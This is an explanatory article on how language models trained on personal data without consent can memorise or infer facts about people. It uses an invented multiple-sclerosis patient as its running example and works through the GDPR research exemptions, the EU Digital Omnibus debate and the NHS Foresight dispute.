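# Training on personal data without consent: what a model may later reveal or infer

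## How personal data enters a model without consent, and how it can come out

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting one word after another. Developers train it on a vast body of existing text, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the program to improve its predictions. Much of that text concerns real people, most of whom never agreed to this use of it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data broadly, as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A post under a made-up name therefore counts if someone could identify its author by means they might reasonably use.

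Most personal data gets into training as a by-product. The AI company Anthropic says it trains on public web pages, third-party datasets, some of its users' conversations and material it generates itself. It says it is not looking for information about particular people but will incidentally collect some. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions public forums and blogs. There is too much text for anyone to read it all first. FineWeb, a collection of web text for training, holds up to 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues' *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from. Medical records, by contrast, usually come from a hospital or patient registry that hands them over for research.

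Maria is an invented patient with multiple sclerosis. Her hospital wrote clinical notes to treat her. Some years later, it gave them to a university research group in a dataset of several thousand patients whose first drug had stopped working. The hospital's software removed the name field from every file, but it missed Maria's full name, which a doctor had typed into the body of one note. The group trained a language model on the notes and on a large collection of web pages. The pages included a public gardening forum where Maria posts under a pseudonym and has never named her illness. Nobody asked Maria for permission to use the notes or the posts.

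### What training does to text

Maria's note includes the line "diagnosed with multiple sclerosis in March 2019". The training procedure gives the model the opening words, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's internal numbers very slightly to make that word a little more probable. It repeats this for each word in the collection.

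Those internal numbers are the weights, or parameters. They sit on the connections between layers of simple computing units and together determine what the model outputs. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million in 2018, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a trillion in 2025. After training, the model keeps its weights but no longer has access to the documents.

A model mostly learns general patterns from its training text: that "sclerosis" often follows "multiple", that neurologists treat multiple sclerosis, that clinical notes put dates after diagnoses. But it also memorises some passages, which means it stores them in its weights and can reproduce them. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis of privacy harm from AI, lists the conditions that earlier experiments linked to more memorisation: rare or unique sequences, duplicated text, larger models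 and longer prompts. A doctor's note about one patient meets the first condition, since it is among the most unusual texts in a training set.

OpenAI states that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", and Anthropic that models "do not store text like a database". But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in mathematical form, and that people may still be able to extract it. The companies are right that the model contains no file on Maria that anyone could open, but her note might still come out. KC and colleagues recount that researchers recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names and contact details. OpenAI itself treats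 such repetition as a risk, and removes duplicates from its training text to reduce it.

One legal consequence is that data protection law may apply to the model as well as the dataset. The European Data Protection Board does not treat every trained model as anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even unintentionally, are both insignificant. Regulators judge this case by case.

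### Why a fact carries no label

Unlike a hospital archive, a model's weights hold no record of where a note came from, who released it or under what agreement. By default they do not link back to the training data, as Hohensinner and colleagues put it, and researchers still do not know in general where in the weights a given piece of knowledge is stored. Training adjusts the same weights for Maria's note, a neurology textbook and a gardening thread.

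Asking the model for its source does not solve this, because it generates a citation the same way it generates any other text. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects earlier measurements in which models invented 86% and up to 91.4% of the references they gave from memory. Those figures come from 2023 and 2024 studies of models that developers have since replaced, but the cause is the training method. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues argue in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) that ordinary training makes no provision for attribution.

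A model can learn source labels if its developer writes them into the training text beforehand. Khalifa and colleagues attached an identifier to each document in a set of fictitious biographies, trained a model on the result, and then taught it to give the identifier along with its answer. The model did this reasonably well, even for documents left out of the second stage. Huang and colleagues used Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, and found that attaching a title to each document worked poorly when a question called for paraphrase. They had another model restate each fact in many forms alongside its title, and citation precision rose by up to 30.2 percentage points. In both studies the labels identified documents, not the legal basis for using them. For Maria's note, that basis lies in an agreement between the hospital and the research group, and the note itself does not mention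 it.

A model's weights keep a faint trace of when it learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a small model on six similar datasets one after another. A simple classifier could then use the model's internal activity to tell early material from late about 90% of the time. The experimenters controlled the training order, and the trace doesn't show where the material came from or whether anyone gave permission to use it.

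The more dependable way to trace an output is to search the training text from outside the model. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this across trillions of tokens. The tool looks for exact matches, which makes it fragile. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in computer code stopped the tool from matching longer passages. Only people who have the training text can use this method.

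A model therefore cannot reliably follow a rule such as "Do not repeat anything we obtained without consent", because its weights do not record which data was obtained with consent. It can respond to features of the request and of its own draft answer, such as a private person's name next to a diagnosis. A rule based on where the data came from has to be applied outside the model, for instance to the dataset before training or to outputs, which a separate program can check against the dataset.

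### Consent and the other grounds for using data

Under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as consent, which means the person freely agrees to a specified use. A controller (whoever decides why and how to use the data) may instead rely on a public-interest task set out in law or on a legitimate interest. To rely on a legitimate interest, it must identify a lawful and clearly stated interest, show that the processing is necessary to pursue it, and satisfy itself that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

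A research exemption relaxes particular rules for research, on conditions, but does not by itself supply a legal basis. The most important of these rules for Maria is purpose limitation, under which data collected for one purpose may not be used for an incompatible one. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), published for consultation, presume that later research is compatible with the original purpose. The research group must still have a legal basis, adopt safeguards and, because her notes concern health, meet an additional condition for sensitive data.

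Maria's two sets of data may therefore have different legal bases, even within one model. The use of her notes might rest on public interest together with the research rules, and the use of her forum posts on legitimate interest, the basis OpenAI gives for using personal information in its own training data. Neither use is unlawful merely because Maria did not consent.

Lawyers have disputed how far legitimate interest covers AI training, and European governments now want to write that use into the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. A new article would let developers rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI models without consent, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report. The governments would keep the existing definition of personal data, as White notes in *EU member states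 finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The proposal is not yet law, and its wording could change in negotiations after the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

Even when a company says users have a choice, that choice can be limited. In *Position*, a paper arguing that privacy research focuses too narrowly on memorisation, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed the September 2025 terms of four large chatbot providers. All four used consumers' conversations for training unless the user opted out, with some exceptions for paying customers. At OpenAI and Anthropic, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button could allow a whole conversation to be used for training even after the user had opted out.

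### Three ways the model can expose Maria

In the simplest case, the model repeats a line of her record. Someone types the first words of the doctor's note, and the model completes it with her name and diagnosis. This is called extraction, and the repeated text is itself the evidence that the note was in the training data. Extraction is easier for someone who already knows how the text begins, but an ordinary user can also trigger it by accident.

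Membership inference can reveal that Maria's record was in the training data, without reproducing any of it. The person attempting it must already have the record, or something close to it. He compares how confidently the model predicts that text with how confidently it predicts similar texts that were not in its training data. Unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training set, but this evidence is statistical and he can be wrong. In Maria's case, the dataset covers only patients whose first drug had failed, so a former partner with a copy of her 2019 note would learn that her first drug later failed, which the note could not have told him. KC and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a model's training data came from a hospital and membership shows that the person was a patient there.

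Attribute inference doesn't require the hospital notes. Over the years Maria has told the gardening forum that hot weather blurs her sight, that her left hand goes numb, and that she misses a weekend's planting every six months because of an infusion. Someone pastes these posts into a chat with the model and asks what is wrong with the writer. The answer is that she probably has multiple sclerosis. If the person asking also knows who is behind the pseudonym, he now has a diagnosis for Maria. The EDPB treats statistically inferred information about a person as personal data whether or not it is accurate, so data protection law would still apply if the guess were wrong.

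This case differs from the other two because it doesn't depend on Maria's own data being in the training set. If the research group had left out her notes and posts, the model could not have repeated her note or revealed that her data was used in training. It would still have inferred her illness, because it learned about multiple sclerosis from textbooks and thousands of other patients. Mireshghallah and Li make the same distinction between the model as a data store and the model as an inference engine. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. If a user asks about Maria by name and the model answers that she has multiple sclerosis, the answer reads the same whether it came from her note or was inferred from whatever else the user typed.

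Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They found that 92% dealt with the leakage of training data or with cryptographic protection for users' chats. Less than 8% dealt with inference about people, leaks through AI agents, or the use of web search to gather scattered facts.

A chatbot can expose information about Maria from sources other than its weights. It might look her up on the web, or bring up something she said last month because its operator keeps a file of past conversations. She could ask the operator to show her that file or delete it, which she cannot do with information spread across a trillion weights.

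### Whose duty, and to do what

The GDPR places duties on controllers, not on models. Controllers must comply with its principles and be able to demonstrate that they do. For people in Europe, Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as the controller for personal data in training. Maria's case may involve several controllers: the hospital that released the notes, the group that trained the model and any company that later offers the model to the public. A behavioural obligation here is something controllers must make the model do or not do. For example, they might have to prevent it from completing the doctor's note while still letting it answer general questions about multiple sclerosis.

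Lawyers can reasonably differ over when Maria's claim begins. On one view, memorising her note is already a use of her data that needs a legal basis, and if there was none, the model's later refusals don't correct that. This view focuses mainly on what the research group did before the model answered any questions. On another view, a memorised note that nobody has extracted is like a document in a locked archive. The duty is to keep it locked, so the model's behaviour matters most. KC and colleagues take a position between the two. They hold that memorisation needs justification from the start, and that the harm becomes more serious as the information becomes easier to reach or infer outside its original setting.

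Because Maria did not consent, the people who build and run the model may have some obligations about how it behaves that they would not otherwise have. At least one obligation seems not to depend on the missing consent. Even if she had signed a form agreeing to research on multiple sclerosis, her signature would hardly permit the model to recite her note to a stranger.

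## What research exemptions allow and what they require in return

Maria did not sign a consent form, so the research group has to rely on rules that let it use her notes without her consent. Several articles of the GDPR relax the usual requirements on reusing data for a new purpose, handling health data, informing people, erasing their data on request and stopping when they object. Each exception depends on Article 89(1), which requires safeguards for the people the data describes. The most detailed official interpretation is in the EDPB's guidelines on research, which the Board adopted as a draft for public consultation on 15 April 2026, so the final wording may differ.

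### What counts as research

An organisation that wants the lighter rules must be able to show that it is doing scientific research, but no article of the GDPR defines the term. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages that accompany EU laws, the term should be read broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. The Board adds that the term cannot go beyond its common meaning, and lists six factors that indicate genuine research.

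If a project meets all six factors, the Board presumes that it is research. A project that misses some can still qualify, but the controller has to justify calling it research. The Board illustrates the factors with a hypothetical start-up that develops generative AI and works with a university faculty to study bias in AI models.

| Factor | What the draft asks for | The start-up studying bias |
|---|---|---|
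| Method | A systematic approach, for example with a research plan and a hypothesis | Its funder requires established scientific methods |
| Ethics | Respect for the ethical standards of the field | The university's ethics board reviews the project |
| Openness | Verifiable results that others can see and criticise | The partners publish a peer-reviewed paper |
| Independence | Qualified researchers who choose their own questions and methods | The funder leaves the design to the researchers, who include university staff |
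| Aim | Growth of society's knowledge and wellbeing, possibly alongside profit | Other researchers benefit from the paper, and the company may still use the results commercially |
| Contribution | Potential to add to knowledge or apply it in a new way | The Board does not discuss this factor |

The Board accepts this project as research. It does not accept an analysis of customers' purchases by a retailer's marketing staff, because nobody outside the company reviews the work or sees the results, and the work's only aim is commercial.

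Much commercial AI training falls between these two cases. A company can seek profit and still qualify, but it may not meet the requirements for openness and independence. A company that trains a chatbot and publishes neither its data nor its methods would struggle to show that outsiders can criticise its conclusions, although the draft allows some secrecy to protect trade secrets. The start-up qualifies because of how it studies bias, so it would need a separate justification for any model it trains to sell. Maria's research group can qualify more easily if it follows a plan, has ethical approval and publishes its findings.

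### From the clinic to the training set

Anyone who wants to use a patient's notes for something other than her treatment, without her consent, normally has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked and how the new use could affect her. Article 5(1)(b) removes that step for research by presuming that research is compatible with the original purpose. The presumption covers both the hospital that hands over the notes and the group that receives them, and it lapses if someone later uses the data for anything other than research.

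A controller must check its legal basis separately. In one of the Board's examples, a private institute collects public social media posts to study how people write a dialect, then wants to reuse them to build a spelling app for a second research project. The institute does not have to compare the two purposes, but it must still weigh its interest in the research against the interests of the people who wrote the posts. The social value of research counts heavily in the institute's favour. A controller can often keep its original legal basis, but this is harder when the basis was consent, since people who agreed to one use have not necessarily agreed to the next.

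A public university would normally rely on a national law that makes research part of its public task. Private bodies can do the same if the law covers them. If it doesn't, they can rely on legitimate interest, which public authorities cannot use when carrying out their tasks.

Maria's notes must also satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. The research exception, Article 9(2)(j), applies only if another EU or national law provides for it and contains specific measures to protect people. The Board lists laws that may qualify, including section 27(1) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act and section 10 of Denmark's Data Protection Act, but has not reviewed them. Countries may also add their own conditions for health data. A research group in one member state may therefore be allowed to use a note that a group in another cannot use.

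The forum posts raise the same issue, although Maria never named her illness there. The Board counts data as sensitive if someone could deduce sensitive facts from it, and a numb left hand is a health matter in any case. Another exception covers data that a person has "manifestly" made public through a clear and deliberate act. It applies only to what the person disclosed, so someone who publishes one fact about their health has not made the rest public. Researchers could argue that Maria chose to publish her symptoms, but they could hardly argue that she chose to publish a diagnosis they worked out from those symptoms.

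### Telling people, erasing data and accepting objections

Maria's consent was not required, but she should probably have been told how her data would be used. When a university studies patient records from a health centre, the Board expects the centre to tell patients that it is passing on their data, and the university to tell them about the research. Because the centre has the patients' addresses, the Board suggests that the university give the centre the information to send to them.

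Under Article 14(5)(b), a controller that obtained data from someone else need not inform people individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The draft's examples of disproportionate effort include a national registry with many outdated addresses and a dataset more than ten years old. The exemption also applies if notice would seriously impair the research. The Board gives the example of researchers studying reports of suspected child abuse. If they told the alleged abusers, those people would object and the study would fail.

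The Board warns controllers not to use this exception routinely. Maria's group has several thousand patients and a hospital that probably still has most of their addresses, so its case for the exception looks weak. Even a controller that qualifies has to make the information public, for example on a website.

To have the group delete her notes, Maria first needs one of the ordinary grounds for erasure, such as that the group no longer needs them. Article 17(3)(d) then lets the group refuse only if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, which the Board regards as a high bar. The size of the study matters, because a project with thousands of patients can usually do without one patient's data, but a project with a handful may not. Researchers who are still tracking a trend over time also have a better case for refusing. If the group deletes her notes from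 the dataset, that does not change a model it has already trained on them.

Maria can also object to the use of her data on grounds relating to her own situation. Outside research, a controller that relies on public interest or legitimate interest must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons that override hers. Under Article 21(6), researchers can also refuse an objection if they need the data for a task in the public interest. A company that relies on legitimate interest can do the same if its interest coincides with a public one. The controller must still consider the person's particular situation. The Board gives the example of someone with a disease so rare that others could recognise her even in data without names. Maria has at least as good a reason to object, because her full name appears in the body of a note.

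### Safeguards, and what they mean for a model's output

These exceptions all refer to Article 89(1), so a group that neglects the Article's safeguards weakens its claim to every exception. The Article starts with data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose needs. Researchers must use anonymous data if they can do the work with it. Otherwise, they should pseudonymise the data, replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key elsewhere. They may use data that directly identifies people only where this is strictly necessary. The Board also expects them to use up-to-date methods and keep checking that the methods work.

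Researchers don't need Maria's name to study multiple sclerosis drugs, so the hospital missed the most basic of these safeguards when it left her name in the note. The research group also failed to catch the mistake.

Paragraph 170 of the draft lists further safeguards, which controllers choose according to the risks. They include ethics committees, confidentiality duties, staff training, and secure computer systems that let researchers analyse records without taking copies. Consent is also listed, because a controller that relies on another legal basis can still ask people whether they agree. If it does so as a safeguard, it must respect their answers.

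One safeguard in paragraph 170 is to protect personal data, for instance by anonymising it, when researchers publish or otherwise disseminate their results. The Board states elsewhere in the draft that publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only in certain fields, such as political science research on politicians, or with the person's consent. None of the paragraph's safeguards mentions a trained model. But a model the group releases is a result of its research in any ordinary sense, and the Board already accepts that a model can contain personal data. If the model completes Maria's note for a stranger, the group has disseminated her diagnosis.

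The list also includes a guarantee that nobody will use the research results to influence or affect the participants, directly or indirectly. The Board makes an exception for medicine, where results may properly change a participant's care. Maria's neurologist could prescribe a different drug because of what the study found, but an employer who asked the model about her health would be using the research against her. The group can enforce this guarantee while it alone runs the model. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy, and the group can do little to keep its promise.

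Other safeguards on the list would bind whoever receives the data, through contracts that forbid other uses and penalties for trying to re-identify people. A group that shares a model could attach similar terms to it. The Board's example of a secure system is stricter. A public agency lets approved researchers study pupils' records remotely, including notes by teachers and school nurses on wellbeing, but they may download only aggregated data that contains no personal data. If the same rule applied to AI models, researchers could not download one that had memorised any of those notes.

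The Board tells controllers to analyse, before they start, the risks of publishing or sharing results, including stigma, discrimination and harm to relatives. For a language model, that analysis would have to cover what the model might reveal to its users.

### American and British rules

In the United States, the rules depend on who funds the research and who holds the data. The Common Rule (45 CFR part 46) covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or support. Section 46.104(d)(4) exempts some reuse of existing information from the usual consent requirement. It applies, for example, if the information is publicly available, or if researchers record it so that nobody can readily identify the people and undertake not to contact or re-identify them. It also applies to certain research with health records already governed by federal health privacy rules. An American group could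 probably use Maria's forum posts because they are public. Her note would not count as unidentifiable while her name was in it, so the group would need the exemption for health records or a waiver of consent.

An institutional review board, the ethics committee that oversees such research, can waive consent under section 46.116(f). It must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk, that researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver, and that the waiver will not harm people's rights and welfare. If the researchers want identifiable data, the board must also find that they could not practicably do the study without such data. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform those people afterwards.

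Hospitals must also follow the privacy rule under HIPAA, a 1996 federal law on health insurance. Section 164.512(i) lets a hospital release records for research without the patients' permission if a review board or privacy board approves. The researchers need a plan to protect identifiers and, in most cases, to destroy them at the earliest opportunity. They must also promise in writing not to reuse the records or pass them on, with limited exceptions such as oversight of the research. If they then published a model that could reproduce Maria's note, they would find it hard to argue that they had kept this promise.

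These American rules mainly govern whether researchers may have the data. They give Maria no general right to have her record erased from a study later.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a definition of scientific research to the UK's version of the GDPR. It covers any research, including technological development, that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. A public health study must also be in the public interest. A British company can qualify more easily than one assessed against the Board's six factors, because the definition does not require it to publish its work or show that its researchers are independent.

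British law makes some protection of participants from the effects of research a condition of using the exemption, while the European Board lists such protection as one option. A controller in Britain fails the safeguards requirement if its use of the data is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. It also fails if it uses the data to make decisions about a particular person, except in approved medical research.

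### Scraping the web on legitimate interest

Suppose a company, rather than the university group, had copied Maria's gardening posts to train a commercial chatbot. None of the research exceptions would help the company unless it could show that it was doing research. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft adopted on 7 July, covers private organisations in this position. The Board thinks they most probably cannot rely on consent as a legal basis, because a scraper has no contact with the people whose posts it copies. Posting something publicly does not amount to consent either. That leaves legitimate interest as the usual basis.

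To assess necessity, the Board asks whether something less intrusive, such as narrower data collection or synthetic data, would serve the company's purpose equally well. In the balancing of interests, the social value of science counts in a research group's favor, an advantage that a company building a product lacks.

Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. The Board thinks members of Maria's forum can expect an AI developer to use their posts if the forum is open to everyone, sets no barriers and tells them that others may scrape it, but not if it blocks automated copying and states that it does not allow AI training. Under the draft, a developer cannot rely on legitimate interest if it collects voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no extra steps to protect people or prevent misuse. A developer of a text model generally can if it uses only content that people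 have clearly made public, limits memorisation, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources.

Developers that scrape personal data do not always have to tell each person, but the Board says that controllers outside research, archiving and statistics should not rely on this exemption routinely. It accepts a public notice from a developer that collects 20 years of posts, without direct identifiers, from thousands or millions of people. A developer that takes two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 members, with their names and email addresses, has to write to each of them.

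The company has no research exception to Article 9, so health data remains a problem for it. The Board draws on a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about search engines to suggest some leeway for sensitive data that a scraper collects unintentionally, despite efforts to avoid it. The conditions include filters that stop the finished system from revealing such data to users. The scraping draft's requirements for a model's behaviour are therefore more explicit than those in the list of research safeguards.

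The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets people copy works, under certain conditions, for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. This can protect a developer against a copyright claim over a forum post, but Article 28 still requires anyone who handles personal data under the directive to comply with the GDPR. In the Board's example of the acceptable text model, respecting copyright opt-outs is only one of several points in the developer's favour.

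### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, could change both the definition of research and the rules for commercial training. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reproduces the proposed definition. Research would have to add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways, aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and respect the ethical standards of its field. It could also support innovation and serve a commercial interest. These conditions match three of the Board's six factors but leave out a systematic method, openness and independence, so a company that keeps its work secret could meet the Commission's definition more easily than the Board's.

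The two members of the European Parliament who lead its work on the package disagree about how to define research. According to Wyber, Aura Salla's definition follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's limits research to autonomous work in the public interest and drops the sentence about commercial interests. Some of their colleagues want the law to confirm that training and testing AI can be research if it meets the general conditions. Others want to exclude AI development altogether, or to leave research undefined. Wyber, who argues from the standpoint of researchers, universities and libraries, replies that without a definition, regulators and courts would continue to decide case by case what counts as research.

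National governments have changed course more than once. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary from a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of the research definition in an early Council compromise. In April 2026 the governments also opposed the new article on AI training, Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The EU's own data protection bodies had supported the article, provided that it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). By June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that much of the reform had shrunk to non-binding recitals and guidance from the Board.

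Ireland then took over the Council presidency and revived the article as Article 88bis. The position that governments agreed on 21 October includes the article and, as White reports, new safeguards meant to allow the use of sensitive data in AI training. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, adds that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that people would keep a right to object.

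Supporters say the article would mostly confirm existing practice. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* argues that data protection authorities have already accepted legitimate interest as a basis for AI in many decisions, but that as long as the GDPR does not mention it, European companies and their investors carry a legal risk that foreign competitors do not. Critics think the article would change a great deal. *AI* (2026), by Max Schrems's privacy group noyb, calls it a "digital expropriation" that would make almost any use of personal data lawful if it happened in the context of AI, including the use of data people typed into chats or social media decades ago. The group adds that the article's safeguards would apply even without it. Teachers' unions had objected to the leaked draft in September, in ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), because of what it would let large technology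 companies do with data about students and staff.

The two sides disagree about whether companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. KIberblick's summary of the article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, which contains that test. If companies must still apply the test in full, the change is smaller than noyb fears. If courts decide that the article already settles the test in companies' favor, Maria might only be able to object, and she would first have to find out that a company had used her posts.

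Parliament still has to settle its own position, and its political groups were far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). On 27 November, Science Europe welcomed the progress in the Council's text in its *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, but asked for further changes so that the law defines research by its methods and not by its expected contribution to innovation.

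That definition would still matter if Article 88bis became law. A company could then train on Maria's posts without calling the work research. But the work would have to qualify as research for the company to rely on the presumption that a new purpose is compatible with the old one, or on the research grounds for refusing her requests to erase the data or stop using it.

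## When a research model is put to another use

Suppose Maria's research group has met every condition of the research rules, and a company then offers to buy its model. The GDPR makes it easier to move personal data into research than out of it, because the presumption of compatibility covers only the move into research. In paragraph 19 of its draft guidelines on research, the EDPB says that a controller moving data from research to another purpose should carry out the ordinary compatibility test. The exceptions are archiving in the public interest, historical research and statistics, which have the same presumption as research.

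Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what the controller must consider: the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the people concerned, and whether safeguards such as pseudonymisation protect them. The controller can skip this test if those people consent to the new use or a law that meets certain conditions allows it.

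### A research app that becomes a product

In the Board's dialect example, the institute needs no such test for its spelling app, because it uses the app to study how people's writing improves. If the institute sold the app, a case the Board does not discuss, it would need to carry out the test, and the result would depend largely on what the app contained.

If the app contained only a list of dialect words and their usual spellings, the institute could probably justify the new use. The two purposes are close, and a word list reveals nothing about the people whose posts went into it. Those people did not expect anyone to make a product from their posts, but the consequences for them are slight. If the app instead ran a language model trained on the full posts, a customer might type half a sentence and receive the rest of someone's message about an illness. The institute would then have a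 much weaker case unless it could show that the model did not reproduce posts.

Even if it passed, the institute could no longer count the social value of research in its favour when weighing its interests against the writers', or use the research exception for sensitive data. It would also have to tell people about the new purpose first, unless an exemption applied.

The institute could avoid a change of purpose by planning the product from the start, since the Board accepts that a controller may collect data for several purposes at once. But the commercial purpose would then need its own legal basis from the first day.

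If a hospital buys the model to predict relapses, that use is close to the treatment for which Maria's doctor wrote the notes. An insurer that buys it to set premiums would be using it for a purpose far from her treatment, and could do her more harm. If the model still contains her data, either buyer also needs an exception for health data.

The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the GDPR, has a similar boundary. It exempts models built and used solely for scientific research, and much of companies' pre-launch testing. Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026) summarises a paper by Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, who sees no justification for either exemption. By the time a model loses the exemption, its developer has already trained it, so the GDPR has to protect people during training.

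### Foresight

A dispute in England was about whether a model had been used outside its original purpose at all. Foresight is a generative model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on National Health Service (NHS) records. It reads a patient's history as a series of coded events, such as diagnoses and hospital admissions, and predicts the next event much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The developers' slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), mention a first version trained on 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes a national version trained on records of about 57 million people, with over 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The developers' poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 51 million patients and 13 billion events.

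Some of the records came from general practitioners (GPs), which NHS bodies began collecting during the pandemic for Covid-19 purposes only. According to *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator by the medical confidentiality campaign group medConfidential, the dataset holds the coded GP history of every patient in England except those who had opted out through their practice. NHS England did not apply the separate national opt-out, which covers uses of health data beyond a person's own care, because pandemic work was exempt. medConfidential accepts that exemption for genuine Covid projects. But if Foresight was not one, its training data included the GP records of people who had used only the national opt-out, without a good reason.

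The developers announced the national Foresight model in May 2025. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* said the model could predict events such as heart attacks and new diagnoses, and help the NHS with planning. The announcement also said that the model was "currently restricted to Covid-related research" and that the team was exploring how to widen its scope. The slides say that the model can predict any outcome in its vocabulary, and suggest uses such as preventive care and simulated clinical trials. The restriction therefore limited how the researchers were allowed to use Foresight, though its training had given it much wider abilities.

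The announcement also said that "personal information has been stripped away" from the records. According to medConfidential, NHS England replaces the name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code and leaves every other field unchanged. The group gives the example of a woman who has given birth three or more times. Almost certainly, nobody else in the dataset gave birth on the same set of dates, so anyone who knows those dates could find her entry and read the rest of her medical history. It was unknown whether the model itself could reveal such a history. Chris Tomlinson, who led the research, told New Scientist in May 2025 that the team had not yet tested whether Foresight memorised its training data, but was considering doing so.

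GPs objected first. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) explains that each practice is the controller of its patients' records, which gives GPs a legal as well as a professional stake. A joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said that nobody had told it about the use of Covid data to train an AI model. The College's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). The committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reported that by early June NHS England had paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

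NHS England defended how it had run the project, telling Digital Health News (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025) that the work took place under a data sharing agreement with a consortium of researchers and that a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement. Only approved researchers could enter the secure environment, and NHS staff checked results before they left it.

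medConfidential replied that the advisory group had never considered Foresight. Both accounts may be accurate. Minutes that medConfidential quotes show that the group discussed the consortium's application in June 2020 and July 2021, but work on the national model began only in 2023. Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a charity whose data science centre arranged the researchers' access, approved individual projects under the agreement through its own board. According to medConfidential, NHS England ended that arrangement in June 2025. Its independent advisers then looked at the projects that HDR UK had already approved and was waiting to start, and declined to support most of them at first.

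The ICO was already looking into a complaint from the BMA when medConfidential sent its own. medConfidential says in *The Adolescent Health Study* that the ICO found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the controller, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. It says the ICO also found that HDR UK had not followed NHS England's rules. This account comes from a complainant who disputes the outcome, and the ICO's report does not seem to be public. The ICO's log, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), records only that the ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone asked to see it.

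The project was still paused after the researchers published a preprint about it in August 2026. They had trained several versions of the model, at least one on the full dataset, and measured how well these predicted Covid-related outcomes. Before the pause, they had not asked to take those results out of the secure environment. According to medConfidential, a 2026 government Direction allows wider reuse of the pandemic GP data. That may make a similar project easier to approve, but it does not settle whether the original training complied with the 2020 terms.

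The presumption of compatibility would not have resolved this dispute. Foresight's developers moved data from one research programme to another, which data protection law generally favours, but the doctors complained that the NHS had promised a narrower use than the law required. A controller that collects records on the promise that they will be used only for Covid-19 research has to keep to that limit, even if the law would have allowed a broader one.

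### If the training was unlawful

Selling a lawfully trained research model to an insurer might be a breach, but it would not make the earlier training unlawful. The Board's Opinion 28/2024 addresses the reverse case, in which a developer trains a model unlawfully and someone then wants to use it. Whether that use is lawful depends on whether the model still contains personal data and on who is using it.

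If a developer wants to keep running a model that it trained unlawfully and that still contains personal data, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If it relies on legitimate interest, the breach counts against the developer, for instance because people could not have expected the use. Regulators can also order the developer to delete the data, which would prevent any further use.

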